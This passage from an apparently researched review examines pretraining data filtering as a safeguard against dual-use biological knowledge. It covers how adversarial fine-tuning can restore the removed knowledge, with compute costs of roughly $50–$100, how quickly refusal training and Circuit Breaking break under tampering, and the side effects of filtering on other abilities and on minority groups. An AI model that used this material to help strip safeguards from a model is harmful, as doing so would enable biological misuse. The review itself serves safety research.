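The filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models are poorly suited to such a comparison because O'Brien and colleagues didn't train them to hold conversations or act as agents, and models this small would probably fail at long tasks with or without filtering. A good test would need filtered and unfiltered versions of a much more capable model, working on the same long task with the same search tool. Few organisations outside the largest developers could afford to train them.

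### Supplying documents only to vetted users

A closed model's ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter dual-use material out of the training data, keep it in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher with an approved account would get answers based on the restricted papers, while a member of the public who asked the same question would get an answer from the filtered model alone.

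Rathi and Radford suggest using two models instead, a filtered one for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. The developer wouldn't have to pretrain both from scratch. One of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* has proposed copying the filtered model after midtraining and training the copy on the removed text. Over 99% of users would get the filtered model, while biologists and others who needed the knowledge would register for the unfiltered one.

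A database would be easier to control than the second model. The developer could add or withdraw documents without retraining, and record which documents each user's questions retrieved. Someone who stole the public model's parameters would still have to obtain the documents. The second model would be more convenient for specialists, because it could use the knowledge without searching for it, but its parameters would contain everything the filter kept out of the public version.

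In either arrangement, an ordinary user could still paste a paper into the prompt or ask the model to find one on the web, so the developer would have to screen documents and search results as well as questions. Documents may be easier to screen than questions, because a paper on enhancing viruses is fairly easy to recognise, while a question about one step in it might look like routine laboratory work.

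## How cheaply can removed knowledge be trained back in?

Someone who has a model's parameters can train it on a document, and the model then keeps what it learned, whereas a document pasted into a prompt has to be supplied again in the next conversation. Researchers call this training adversarial fine-tuning when it aims to restore an ability that a safeguard removed or prevented. In public experiments on filtered models, it has cost less than $100 in computing per model. Some of these models recovered fully, but the largest filtered language models still knew less than their unfiltered baseline when the training ended. All the models had fewer than 7 billion parameters, and the tests measured proxies for dangerous ability.

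### Ten thousand steps of training

O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest public test of this kind. They trained their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the target domain. The text was close to ideal for an attacker, because experts had selected it and it included papers that the WMDP-Bio questions were based on. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the baseline's.

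Safeguards added after pretraining have failed much sooner. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) says that conventional ones, such as refusal training, break down after a handful of training steps. Methods designed to resist tampering have typically lasted for tens or hundreds of steps. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, a model protected only by Circuit Breaking returned to the baseline's level after a small part of the training that the filtered models went through.

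That side-by-side test is better evidence than a comparison of step counts across papers. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier papers whose longest attacks lasted between 8 and 3,000 steps, but some teams kept training well after the safeguard had failed. A single step may also use anywhere from a few examples to several dozen.

Another form of tampering, directly altering the filtered models' internal activations, worked better and raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. The attack failed on the cloze test, so the researchers suspect that it made the models better at guessing from the answer choices rather than uncovering hidden knowledge.

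### Did the training restore the lost knowledge?

Two papers give conflicting accounts of the 10,000-step experiment. O'Brien and colleagues present it as evidence that filtering resists tampering. Maiwald and colleagues, who ran the study of protein models, cite the 10,000 steps as the amount of training needed "to recover the lost performance", and estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100.

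The original results support the first account. The researchers stopped training after 10,000 steps, before the filtered models had caught up with the baseline. In its plain-language post, EleutherAI calls the filtered models "noticeably worse" than the baseline even after the attack. The paper plots the remaining gap but doesn't list the final accuracies, so readers can only estimate how much of the knowledge came back.

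Maiwald and colleagues' cost estimate still holds for the price of the run. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover all four training runs. On that reading, one run would use close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. The usual estimate of training compute, six operations per parameter per token, gives a similar figure. For 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, it comes to about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, which would take one modern chip about ten hours at typical efficiency.

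Spending $50 recovered part of the removed knowledge, and nobody has published what a full recovery would cost. It would presumably cost more with the same text and method. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that their attacks show only the least an attacker could achieve, and a better attack might recover more for the same money.

The attack may have fallen short because it used much less text than the filter had removed. Even the narrowest filter in the experiment flagged 0.94% of pretraining documents. If those documents were of average length, they contained nearly 5 billion tokens, about 15 times as many as the attack used. Much of that text probably repeated the same facts or was barely related to the test questions, so the ratio exaggerates the shortage. Still, it suggests that more computing without more text might not have fully restored the removed knowledge.

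Both accounts also measure recovery against the unfiltered baseline, which doesn't show when a model becomes dangerous. Matching the baseline in this experiment would not have made a filtered model dangerous, because the baseline had only moderate knowledge of the target domain. With a far more capable model, an attacker might need to recover only part of what the filter removed.

### Fine-tuning for harmless purposes

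Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model want to adapt it to their own work. Researchers call this benign fine-tuning, and it can accidentally undo a safeguard. It is also the attack that requires the least effort, since it needs no text about the target domain.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attack, this time training on ordinary encyclopedia text. Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working, so the model it was applied to must still have held the knowledge. The filtered models' scores on the target domain did not change, presumably because those models had much less knowledge to restore.

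This is probably the most useful result for a developer of open-weight models. A company could fine-tune a filtered model on its customer correspondence without restoring the removed knowledge, and an attacker without the target text would gain nothing by training the model on other text.

The result may not extend to fine-tuning on an adjacent domain, since encyclopedia text is too distant from virology to test this. In the protein study, training a filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. A hospital or biotechnology firm that fine-tuned a filtered language model on its own research might accidentally restore some of the target knowledge.

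Filtering out harmful behaviour has given much less protection. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models to comply with harmful requests. One had been trained on ordinary web text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour.

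### Language models that recovered quickly

Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers their models needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss on other medical papers. They compared filtering with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which pushes a model's internal activations for target text in a random direction. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to match the baseline as the unlearned model did, and the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many.

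In this experiment, document filtering was only 1.5 times harder to undo than unlearning. The paper's introduction describes filtering as ten times more robust than unlearning, but that figure is for token removal, the strongest form of filtering tested. O'Brien and colleagues used document filtering.

The unlearned model started out much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as retraining began, as one would expect if it still had the knowledge. The filtered models improved gradually, which looks more like learning new material.

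In a similar experiment, Glarou and Jaggi found that a model of about 1 billion parameters trained with document filtering matched its baseline's loss on medical papers after retraining on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Adding unlearning to document filtering raised this to 150,000 tokens, and using token filtering instead raised it to 230,000. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, the computing for any of these would cost less than a cent.

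A model cannot learn medicine from one novel's worth of text. When knowledge returns this quickly after unlearning, the usual inference is that it was never gone, and the same inference should apply to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed the fifth of the corpus that its classifier rated most medical, but the rest must still have contained many medical passages. The model may have learned a fair amount from those and needed only a little more training to use it.

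The measure probably exaggerates the recovery too. Both teams trained their models on educational web pages, then fine-tuned and tested them on scientific papers. The unfiltered baseline had seen little text of that kind, while the attacked model had just been trained on it. The attacked model could therefore match the baseline's loss partly by learning how medical papers are written, even if it had less medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' baseline had already been trained on many scientific papers, and they tested for recovery with questions. These differences may explain much of why their models resisted training on 3,000 times as much text.

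### Protein and genome models

The protein study is a cleaner test of how much training it takes to teach a model something it never learned. A text filter can misclassify documents about virology, but protein databases record which organism each sequence came from, so Maiwald and colleagues probably missed few viral sequences.

Researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral sequences until each did as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The most expensive case, restoring a 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in hidden letters, took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79. The range is wide because they tested this model at only four points during training.

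| Filtered model | Test of recovery | Training tokens | Computing cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1 billion parameters | Loss on medical papers | 100,000 | Under 1 cent | Full |
| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | WMDP-Bio questions | About 300 million | About $50 | Partial |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Hidden letters in viral proteins | 790 million to 1.3 billion | $47–79 | Full |

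The recovery in the protein models was more than superficial. After further training on laboratory measurements of mutations, the recovered 3-billion-parameter model performed as well as an unfiltered model given the same training. Recovery made models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but in models with 650 million parameters, this loss was less than a tenth of what they had regained on viral proteins, so it would hardly deter an attacker.

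The headline cost is also based on the group of viruses that took longest to relearn, which consists of viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses. At 650 million parameters, relearning the viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens took about a third as much computing. A single dollar figure can therefore overstate the cost of restoring the part of a domain that worries people most.

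These prices are low because an attacker pays to train the model only on the missing subject, which is a small part of what the developer paid to teach it. If a share *p* of the training text belongs to the target domain, training the finished model once on that text costs about *p* times as much as pretraining did. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, 0.94% of roughly 15,600 chip-hours is about 150 chip-hours, or $600 at $4 an hour. For a model that cost $100 million to train, with 0.1% of its text in the target domain, the cost would be about $100,000. These estimates are rough because they assume that the attacker has all the missing text and that a finished model learns from it as well as a new one would.

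Genome models work in a similar way but learn from DNA. The developers of one open-weight model, Evo 2, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Maiwald and colleagues report that Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved several of its dual-use abilities. Without an unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare against, we can't tell whether the model recovered all the abilities it lost through filtering.

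### Do larger models need more retraining?

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more compute to recover removed knowledge, both in total and as a share of their original training compute. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as their language models grew. Whether the two findings conflict is important because, if the share falls with size, filtering will give weaker protection to the largest models, which matter most.

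Much of the difference comes from the amount of pretraining text each team divided by. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so their largest model had about 30 times as much as their smallest. The share could therefore fall steeply even if the number of tokens needed for recovery rose. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so their share could rise only if recovery took more tokens.

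The table below converts the protein study's computing figures into tokens and divides them both ways. The last column shows the hypothetical share if each model had been pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, the usual compute-optimal amount, and had still needed the same number of tokens to recover.

| Protein model | Tokens needed to recover | Share of the 315 billion used | Share at 20 tokens per parameter |
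|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 260–390 million | 0.08–0.12% | 9–13% |
| 650 million parameters | 920 million–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | 7–8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 790 million–1.3 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 1.3–2.2% |

The same amounts of recovery compute give a rising share in one column of the table and a falling share in the other. The token ranges for the two largest models overlap, so the number of tokens needed may not have risen between them. Restoring the larger model took more compute mainly because each token takes about four times as much. For predicting the effects of mutations, the number of tokens did rise between these sizes, from 130–260 million to 260–390 million.

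The choice of denominator is only part of the explanation. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, undoing document filtering took 130,000 tokens for a model with 113 million parameters and 100,000 for one with about 1 billion. Larger models learn more from each example, but filtering also leaves them further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. Maiwald and colleagues found that the second effect outweighed the first in protein models, which needed data from a viral family to do well on it. A language model can learn some medicine from fragments and related subjects, so it may have less to relearn.

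The total cost of retraining matters more to an attacker than the share does. This total rose with model size in the protein study, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The protein evidence covers models only up to 3 billion parameters, and the language evidence is mostly measurements of loss on medical text.

### When is data the real barrier?

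A person who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands, and O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that needing 10,000 steps would by itself stop anyone. They argue instead that an attacker may struggle to get good text to train on. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, about 4,000 times the $50 it costs to train one model on the biology papers.

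That comparison overstates the gap. The $200,000 also paid for exam questions, which an attacker could mostly do without, and for material on other subjects such as hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert effort. Even that estimate assumes an attacker would need text as carefully chosen as a research benchmark. They acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects the result of training on it.

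The main expense in training removed knowledge back in is finding the relevant documents among millions of others and recognising which ones matter. Most of what a filter removes isn't secret, since it came from the public web. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents their filters had removed.

For proteins, even sorting the data takes little work, because public databases already label sequences by organism. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding data out of their estimates. They conclude that developers may need to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data. Encouragingly, they also found that models learned little about one viral family from the others, which suggests that restricting data on a few families could limit what people can train a model to do with those families.

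How well filtering protects against misuse depends on the attacker. It works best against people with no target text or only a few examples, who can strip out a model's refusals but cannot restore knowledge it never had. EleutherAI hopes filtering will be enough against such "data-scarce actors", but does not expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data. A well-funded laboratory or a government could easily afford the experts and computing needed to restore the knowledge.

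The people in between are harder to judge. A biologist may know which papers matter but not how to fine-tune a model. Maiwald and colleagues agree that some attackers may lack that skill today, but AI agents already run much of Kyle O'Brien's experimental work and could do the same for a biologist. A programmer may know how to fine-tune a model but be unable to tell an important paper from a useless one. Someone with both kinds of knowledge faces the lowest barrier, but may also need the model's help least.

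One person who gets past these barriers can also remove them for everyone else by publishing the retrained parameters of an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads those parameters gets the restored knowledge without collecting data or training anything. People already share thousands of models with their safeguards removed. A cost of tens of thousands of dollars might deter most individuals, but it has to deter everyone who is able to pay it and willing to share the result.

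## What does filtering cost in other abilities?

In public experiments, filtering has had little measurable effect on unrelated abilities such as reading comprehension and common sense. It has done more harm in related fields such as general biology, especially when the filter was aggressive. The losses are largest in the domain the filter targets, where a vaccine researcher loses the same help as someone planning an attack. These results come from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and from Anthropic models of undisclosed size. Most are based on standard tests, which could miss losses in narrow areas.

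### Unrelated abilities

O'Brien and colleagues tested their 6.9-billion-parameter models on the MMLU exam questions and three other general tests. PIQA tests common sense about physical tasks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. In the table, "both" means the word list followed by the classifier.

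| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.9% | 76.4% | 55.8% | 47.1% |
| Word list | Word list ("strong") | 43.2% | 75.7% | 55.9% | 47.3% |
| Word list | Both ("weak") | 44.8% | 76.9% | 55.8% | 54.1% |
| Both | Both | 43.9% | 78.4% | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Both | Word list | 43.2% | 77.2% | 55.7% | 48.9% |

The team reports no loss of unrelated abilities. Averaged over the four tests, three of the filtered models scored slightly higher than the baseline, and the strongly filtered one scored half a point lower.

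Most of the weakly filtered model's apparent gain comes from LAMBADA. Without that benchmark, its average lead over the baseline drops from 1.8 points to 0.1. LAMBADA scores can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering. In a separate check in the same paper, the baseline scored 51.9% instead of 47.1%, and further training on multiple-choice questions raised this to 61.6%.

The MMLU scores suggest that filtering causes a small but real loss of general ability. The two models whose midtraining data was filtered with only the word list scored about 1.7 points below the baseline, while the two that had the classifier applied as well scored 0.1 and 1.0 points below it. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance moves a score by only about 0.4 points in either direction, although a second training run on the same data might give a slightly different result. The strong filter removed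 about 9% of the baseline's lead over the 25% guessing rate on MMLU, compared with 46% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark.

Biology alone probably can't explain the lost points. About 5% of MMLU's questions come from its four biology subjects, which include virology and medical genetics. Scores on those subjects would have to fall by more than 30 points to account for the whole drop, which would probably put them below the level expected from guessing. Some of the loss may be in medicine. O'Brien and colleagues also report scores on a version of MMLU without biology, but it still includes medical subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

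Chen and colleagues tested Anthropic's filtered models on prose and code as well as exam questions. For prose and code they used perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, and calculated

score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity).

A score of 1 means no change, and a 3% rise in perplexity gives a score of 0.97. Filtering did not seem to harm prose, code or overall MMLU performance. Mathematics performance improved at some filter thresholds and worsened at others. There is no obvious reason why removing text about weapons would improve a model's mathematics, so these changes are probably noise, but noise of that size could also hide a small loss.

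Rathi and Radford found that filtering had no effect on how well their 1.8-billion-parameter models answered exam questions outside medicine and biology. The filtered models' responses to about 3,000 everyday instructions were very slightly worse. They trained each model only once, so they caution against reading much into so small a difference.

Early filters against toxic text more clearly harmed other abilities. The filtered models that Ngo and colleagues trained did worse than an unfiltered one on LAMBADA and on another language benchmark. In the second benchmark, 2.3% of the examples contained words from their word list, so the filtered models might have done badly only because the test contained offensive text. The researchers then trained two smaller models with 128 million parameters, one on unfiltered text and one on text filtered with the word list. Filtering with the list lowered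 accuracy on LAMBADA from 49.0% to 46.2% and raised perplexity on the other benchmark by 10%. The gaps stayed almost exactly the same when the researchers removed examples with listed words from both tests, so the filtering must have removed something that helped the model with ordinary language.

Among the larger models, adding a second, context-aware filter improved performance on both benchmarks, even though this removed more text. Performance therefore seems to depend more on which text a filter removes than on how much.

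### Adjacent domains

Chen and colleagues expected an aggressive weapons filter to weaken a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology first, because harmless text on these subjects is the easiest to mistake for text about weapons. They tested this with MMLU's chemistry and biology questions and found that the main loss was in these subjects. But at the threshold they chose, none of their tests of harmless abilities showed a significant drop.

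That result has two weaknesses. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results may have made the cost look smaller and the benefit larger. The unfiltered model was also weak, so it probably had little knowledge of advanced chemistry or biology to lose.

Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern when they removed medical content from training data. Token filtering slightly lowered their largest models' biology scores but did not affect their scores in subjects less related to medicine.

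O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable for checking whether a filter damages knowledge it should leave alone, but medical students study both subjects for ordinary reasons, and medical genetics is largely about inherited disease. Any loss in these two subjects shows up only in the overall MMLU score, where they make up about 2% of the questions.

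The remaining biology test is also imprecise. It has about 450 questions, so chance alone moves a score by more than two points in either direction, and a real loss of three points would be hard to detect. It is also multiple-choice, and on the target domain a multiple-choice test showed a much smaller loss than the cloze test did. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested the knowledge the filter was meant to remove more strictly than the biology it was meant to keep.

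Rathi and Radford's measure of biology loss has a similar gap. They tested how well their models predicted biology papers but excluded the medical words, so that the intended loss of medical knowledge would not be counted as a loss of biology knowledge. But biologists often write about disease, and a model that predicts those words poorly is less useful to them.

### Why token filtering does less damage

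Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters at many filtering thresholds. A good filter makes the model much worse at medicine but hardly any worse at biology, so they measured each model's loss on text from both fields. For the same increase in medical loss, token filtering consistently raised biology loss less than document filtering did.

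An invented example shows why. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages of 1,000 words each. Half the words are medical on 100 of the pages, a tenth are medical on another 200, and none are medical on the other 700. The corpus therefore contains 70,000 medical words and 930,000 harmless ones. The token filter in the last row catches 90% of the medical words and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| Filter | Medical words removed | Harmless words removed | Harmless words lost per medical word |
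|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that are half medical | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.0 |
| Documents with any medical words | 70,000 | 230,000 | 3.3 |
| Tokens | 63,000 | 18,600 | 0.3 |

As a document filter becomes stricter, it discards more harmless words for each additional medical word it removes. Removing the first 50,000 medical words loses one harmless word for each. Removing the last 20,000 means discarding pages that are only a tenth medical, which loses nine harmless words for each medical one. The harmless words on all these pages are likely to be about biology, since people tend to write about it alongside medicine. A token filter can keep most of them.

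Token filtering has drawbacks too, such as leaving gaps in sentences where words were removed. Its advantage in biology was also measured by loss, in fairly small models. When Rathi and Radford gave exam questions to their 1.8-billion-parameter models, the token-filtered ones did no better on harmless subjects than the document-filtered one, although they scored lower on some of the medical tests. So at that size, token filtering's advantage was that it removed more of the target knowledge with a similar effect on other abilities.

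### Replacing the lost science

Developers can also limit the damage by choosing what replaces the removed documents. Suppose 100 pages in a corpus of 1,000 are about biology and a filter removes 40 of them. If the developer replaces them with random samples of the remaining text, only two or three of the 40 added pages will be about biology, and the total will drop from 100 to about 62. If the developer uses 40 other biology pages that the filter has cleared, the total stays at 100.

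O'Brien and colleagues used this second method for their weak filter, and that model scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the strongly filtered one. The replacement text may have helped, but the weak filter also removed about half as many midtraining documents. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train models with the same filter but different replacement text.

Replacement preserves the amount of science in the training data, but not the particular facts in the removed documents. A model trained on more text about photosynthesis in place of immunology may do just as well on a general biology exam but worse on immunology questions. Replacement also requires enough suitable text. Rathi and Radford point out that wrongly discarding harmless text matters most when training data is scarce, so it could become a problem for developers who already use most of the good text they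 can find.

### What standard tests could miss

The word list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged roughly 35 million of about 410 million pretraining documents (8.42%). Removing them barely changed the test scores.

General tests show almost no loss after filtering, partly because they mostly cover facts that appear in many documents. If a filter removed 8.42% of documents at random, a fact found in only one document would have an 8.42% chance of disappearing, while a fact found in three would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance.

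But filtering affects some subjects more than others. If a subject often appears alongside words on the filter's list, the filter may remove most of the corpus's material on it. COVID-19 is a likely example. O'Brien and colleagues found that discussion of the pandemic was a common source of false alarms, including articles about its economic and social effects. A filtered model might therefore answer questions about the economy or sport in 2020 and 2021 surprisingly poorly. The team's four general tests probably wouldn't reveal this, because very few of their questions concern those years.

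Filtering probably also removes some knowledge of harmless medicine. Random samples of what the weak filter removed included a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a report on a drug target for patients rejecting a transplanted lung, and an exercise on protein levels in prostate cancer. These have little obvious connection with weapons. The word list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "antimicrobial surfaces", and the strong filter removes any document that contains two terms from the list.

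O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-alarm rates and that removing so much text could affect a model in ways standard benchmarks don't measure. They think better classifiers can solve this. That seems right for articles about oil prices, which a better classifier should recognise as harmless. It is less convincing for immunology, where the same paper may help both a vaccine developer and an attacker.

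Larger models could lose more or less than these experiments suggest. They may be better at learning harmless subjects from the remaining text, as Rathi and Radford argue. But they also learn rare facts that small models don't, and some of those facts may appear only in documents that the filter removes. A test of common knowledge would show only the first effect. Researchers could look for such gaps by writing questions from a random sample of removed documents that reviewers had judged harmless, then comparing how the filtered model and its baseline answer them.

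### Legitimate work inside the target domain

When a filter succeeds, the model becomes less useful to people who need the knowledge it removed. Several of the published WMDP-Bio questions would suit a course on vaccines or gene therapy. One is about which immune response partly protects mice that have had one strain of flu against another, and a second is about which modified viruses are good at delivering genes to cells. Researchers count a filtered model's wrong answers to these questions as a safety gain, even though the missing knowledge would be useful to a scientist working on flu vaccines.

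The medical experiment shows how large such a loss can be for ordinary people. Medicine was only a harmless stand-in, but Rathi and Radford's filtered models did badly on health questions that people really ask. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Another gave a fluent but entirely false answer about dry lips, listing cancer and heart disease as possible causes. A false answer like this could harm a patient more than no answer, so a developer who filters a subject would also need to train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

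None of the three teams tested their models on the daily work of vaccine researchers or security staff, so these experiments don't directly measure how much such people lose. The loss would probably vary a good deal between them, and established specialists could lose the least. A well-funded vaccine laboratory already has the relevant papers and could put them in the model's context, or train an open-weight model on them for perhaps $50 in computing, which is about what it cost to restore part of the knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. A student, a doctor in a small clinic or the only security employee at a small company is less likely to have the papers or the skills.

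A developer can weigh these losses against the misuse that a filter prevents. Suppose that people make *N* legitimate requests in the target domain each year, and that the filter reduces the value of each answer by *c* on average. Suppose also that there are *M* attempts at misuse, that the filter lowers each one's chance of success by *d*, and that a success does harm *H*. The filter is worth having if

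*M* × *d* × *H* > *N* × *c*.

Suppose filtering causes a loss of $5, or a few minutes of a specialist's time, on each of a million legitimate requests a year. The filter then costs $5 million a year. If a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage, as a biological attack might, the filter breaks even by preventing one every 2,000 years. If a successful attack would do $100,000 of damage, as a break-in at a small firm might, the filter has to prevent 50 a year. A filter with the same side effects may therefore be easier to justify for biological weapons than for hacking.

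The hardest number to estimate is *d*. It is close to zero if an attacker can use another model that has the knowledge, find the removed documents, or train the knowledge back in. These options also reduce the loss to legitimate users, but not always by as much. A defender at a bank may have to use the model the bank has approved, while an attacker can choose any model. The average loss *c* can also be misleading because most requests may lose only a few minutes of someone's time, but a delay to a vaccine during an outbreak could outweigh all the other losses.

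None of the three experiments filtered out text about hacking, which is an especially difficult case. Chen and colleagues' result on code therefore shows only that a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons leaves programming ability intact. A filter for attack software would remove text much closer to ordinary programming and could damage that ability much more.

Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use knowledge, because what matters is what the model will do for a given user rather than what it knows. But they consider filtering the safer option as long as methods applied after pretraining remain easy to undo. For closed models, giving trusted users a version with less filtering would reduce the loss of useful abilities. Nobody can control who uses an open-weight model once it is released, so its developer has to choose one level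 of filtering for everyone.

### Whose text gets removed

Filters can also remove more text by or about some groups of people than others, as the early word lists did. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a web collection filtered with a list of obscene words, and found that the filtering coincided with a drop in words that describe groups vulnerable to discrimination. Such words often appear near listed ones for innocent reasons, such as on a page about sexual health or one that quotes a slur to condemn it.

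Xu, Pathak and colleagues raised the same concern in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). O'Brien and colleagues cite both this paper and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) when discussing cultural bias in content moderation.

Filters that consider context make similar mistakes. Ngo and colleagues had 11 reviewers read a sample of the documents that their language-model filter had ranked as most suspect. The reviewers judged 9.4% of them harmful. Another 5.9% explained a sensitive subject or argued against hateful views, and such text was seven times as common in this sample as among documents the filter ranked as safe. An essay against racism uses much the same vocabulary as a racist one, so a filter that removes racist essays will tend to remove some anti-racist ones too.

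Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same web pages, using five samples of about 100,000 English pages each. They identified the people named in the pages using Wikipedia and related databases, and grouped them by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in their study covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

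| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate-speech words | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
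| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed women's names at a higher rate than men's, and the difference was large for the list of obscene words and two of the classifiers. Pornography is part of the reason, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose names these filters removed was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common in the full sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad, but it means that the filters remove particular kinds of women from the data rather than women in general.

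Filtering with the list of obscene words lowered women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to about 21.2%. The web pages already had almost four mentions of men for every mention of women, so even a filter that removed both at the same rate would have left women badly underrepresented.

The two filters in the last rows of the table judge quality by comparing pages with Wikipedia or with pages that Reddit users had shared and approved. They removed far more text than the others, and removed men's names at a higher rate. The Reddit-based filter raised women's share of mentions to about 25%. Both kept a larger share of the sentences that other filters had flagged than of sentences in general, so neither was much use against toxic text.

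Which text is removed also depends heavily on the filter a developer chooses. Of the sentences that FastText flagged as hateful, profanity-check flagged only 36%. The hate-speech list most often matched "slave", which appears in any history of slavery, and "married to", which is almost always harmless.

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people well known enough to be in the databases. Their method cannot detect the loss of text written in a minority dialect, or of text that discusses a group without naming anyone famous, so their results don't show how far newer filters repeat the problem that Dodge and colleagues found.

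Filters for dangerous knowledge could also have uneven effects. The sample of documents removed in *Deep Ignorance* included a popular article about Ebola in West Africa. If much of the English-language writing about a country concerns disease outbreaks, a filter for biological threats may remove an unusually large part of what a model would learn about that country. The English-only classifier also flagged harmless translation exercises, so a similar filter might discard too much text in other languages. Researchers could test for both problems by counting the countries and languages in the removed text, much as Stranisci and Hardmeier counted people.

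## Does filtering change how a model behaves?

Removing examples of bad behaviour from the training data often makes a model behave somewhat better, but this works less reliably than removing knowledge. In some experiments, models trained on some harmful text were easier to correct afterwards than models trained on none. The evidence comes from models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and most of it consists of automatic toxicity scores and answers to artificial test questions.

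### Filtering out toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. In some experiments, they scored documents with the Perspective API, a widely used classifier for toxic (insulting, obscene or threatening) text, and removed those above a threshold. The strictest threshold removed 39% of the C4 web collection, which they used without its usual filter for banned words.

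Models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after every model had been fine-tuned on labelled examples. The model that recognised toxicity best was trained on text from an "inverse" filter, which discarded the least toxic documents.

Filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity, by an average of 2.7% at the strictest threshold. Longpre and colleagues suggest the cause may be that the models had less text to learn from. But average scores rose by 1.7% with the inverse filter, even though it removed 8% of the text. Another possible reason is that toxic documents are often well written. In the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources, books were the most toxic source and one of the best in quality, so a strict filter would remove novels as well as abusive text.

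The reduction in toxic output may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers used the same classifier to filter the training text and to score the models' output. If the classifier tends to miss politely worded contempt, that contempt would stay in the training text, and the test would not count it in the output.

These experiments measured how much toxic text models wrote straight after pretraining. Developers now rarely release a model in that state, and post-training can reduce toxic output. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that developers use pretraining to help models recognise toxicity, and wait until later to reduce toxic output.

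### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic training text makes a model easier to correct later. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%, and trained two models at each proportion to reduce the effect of chance.

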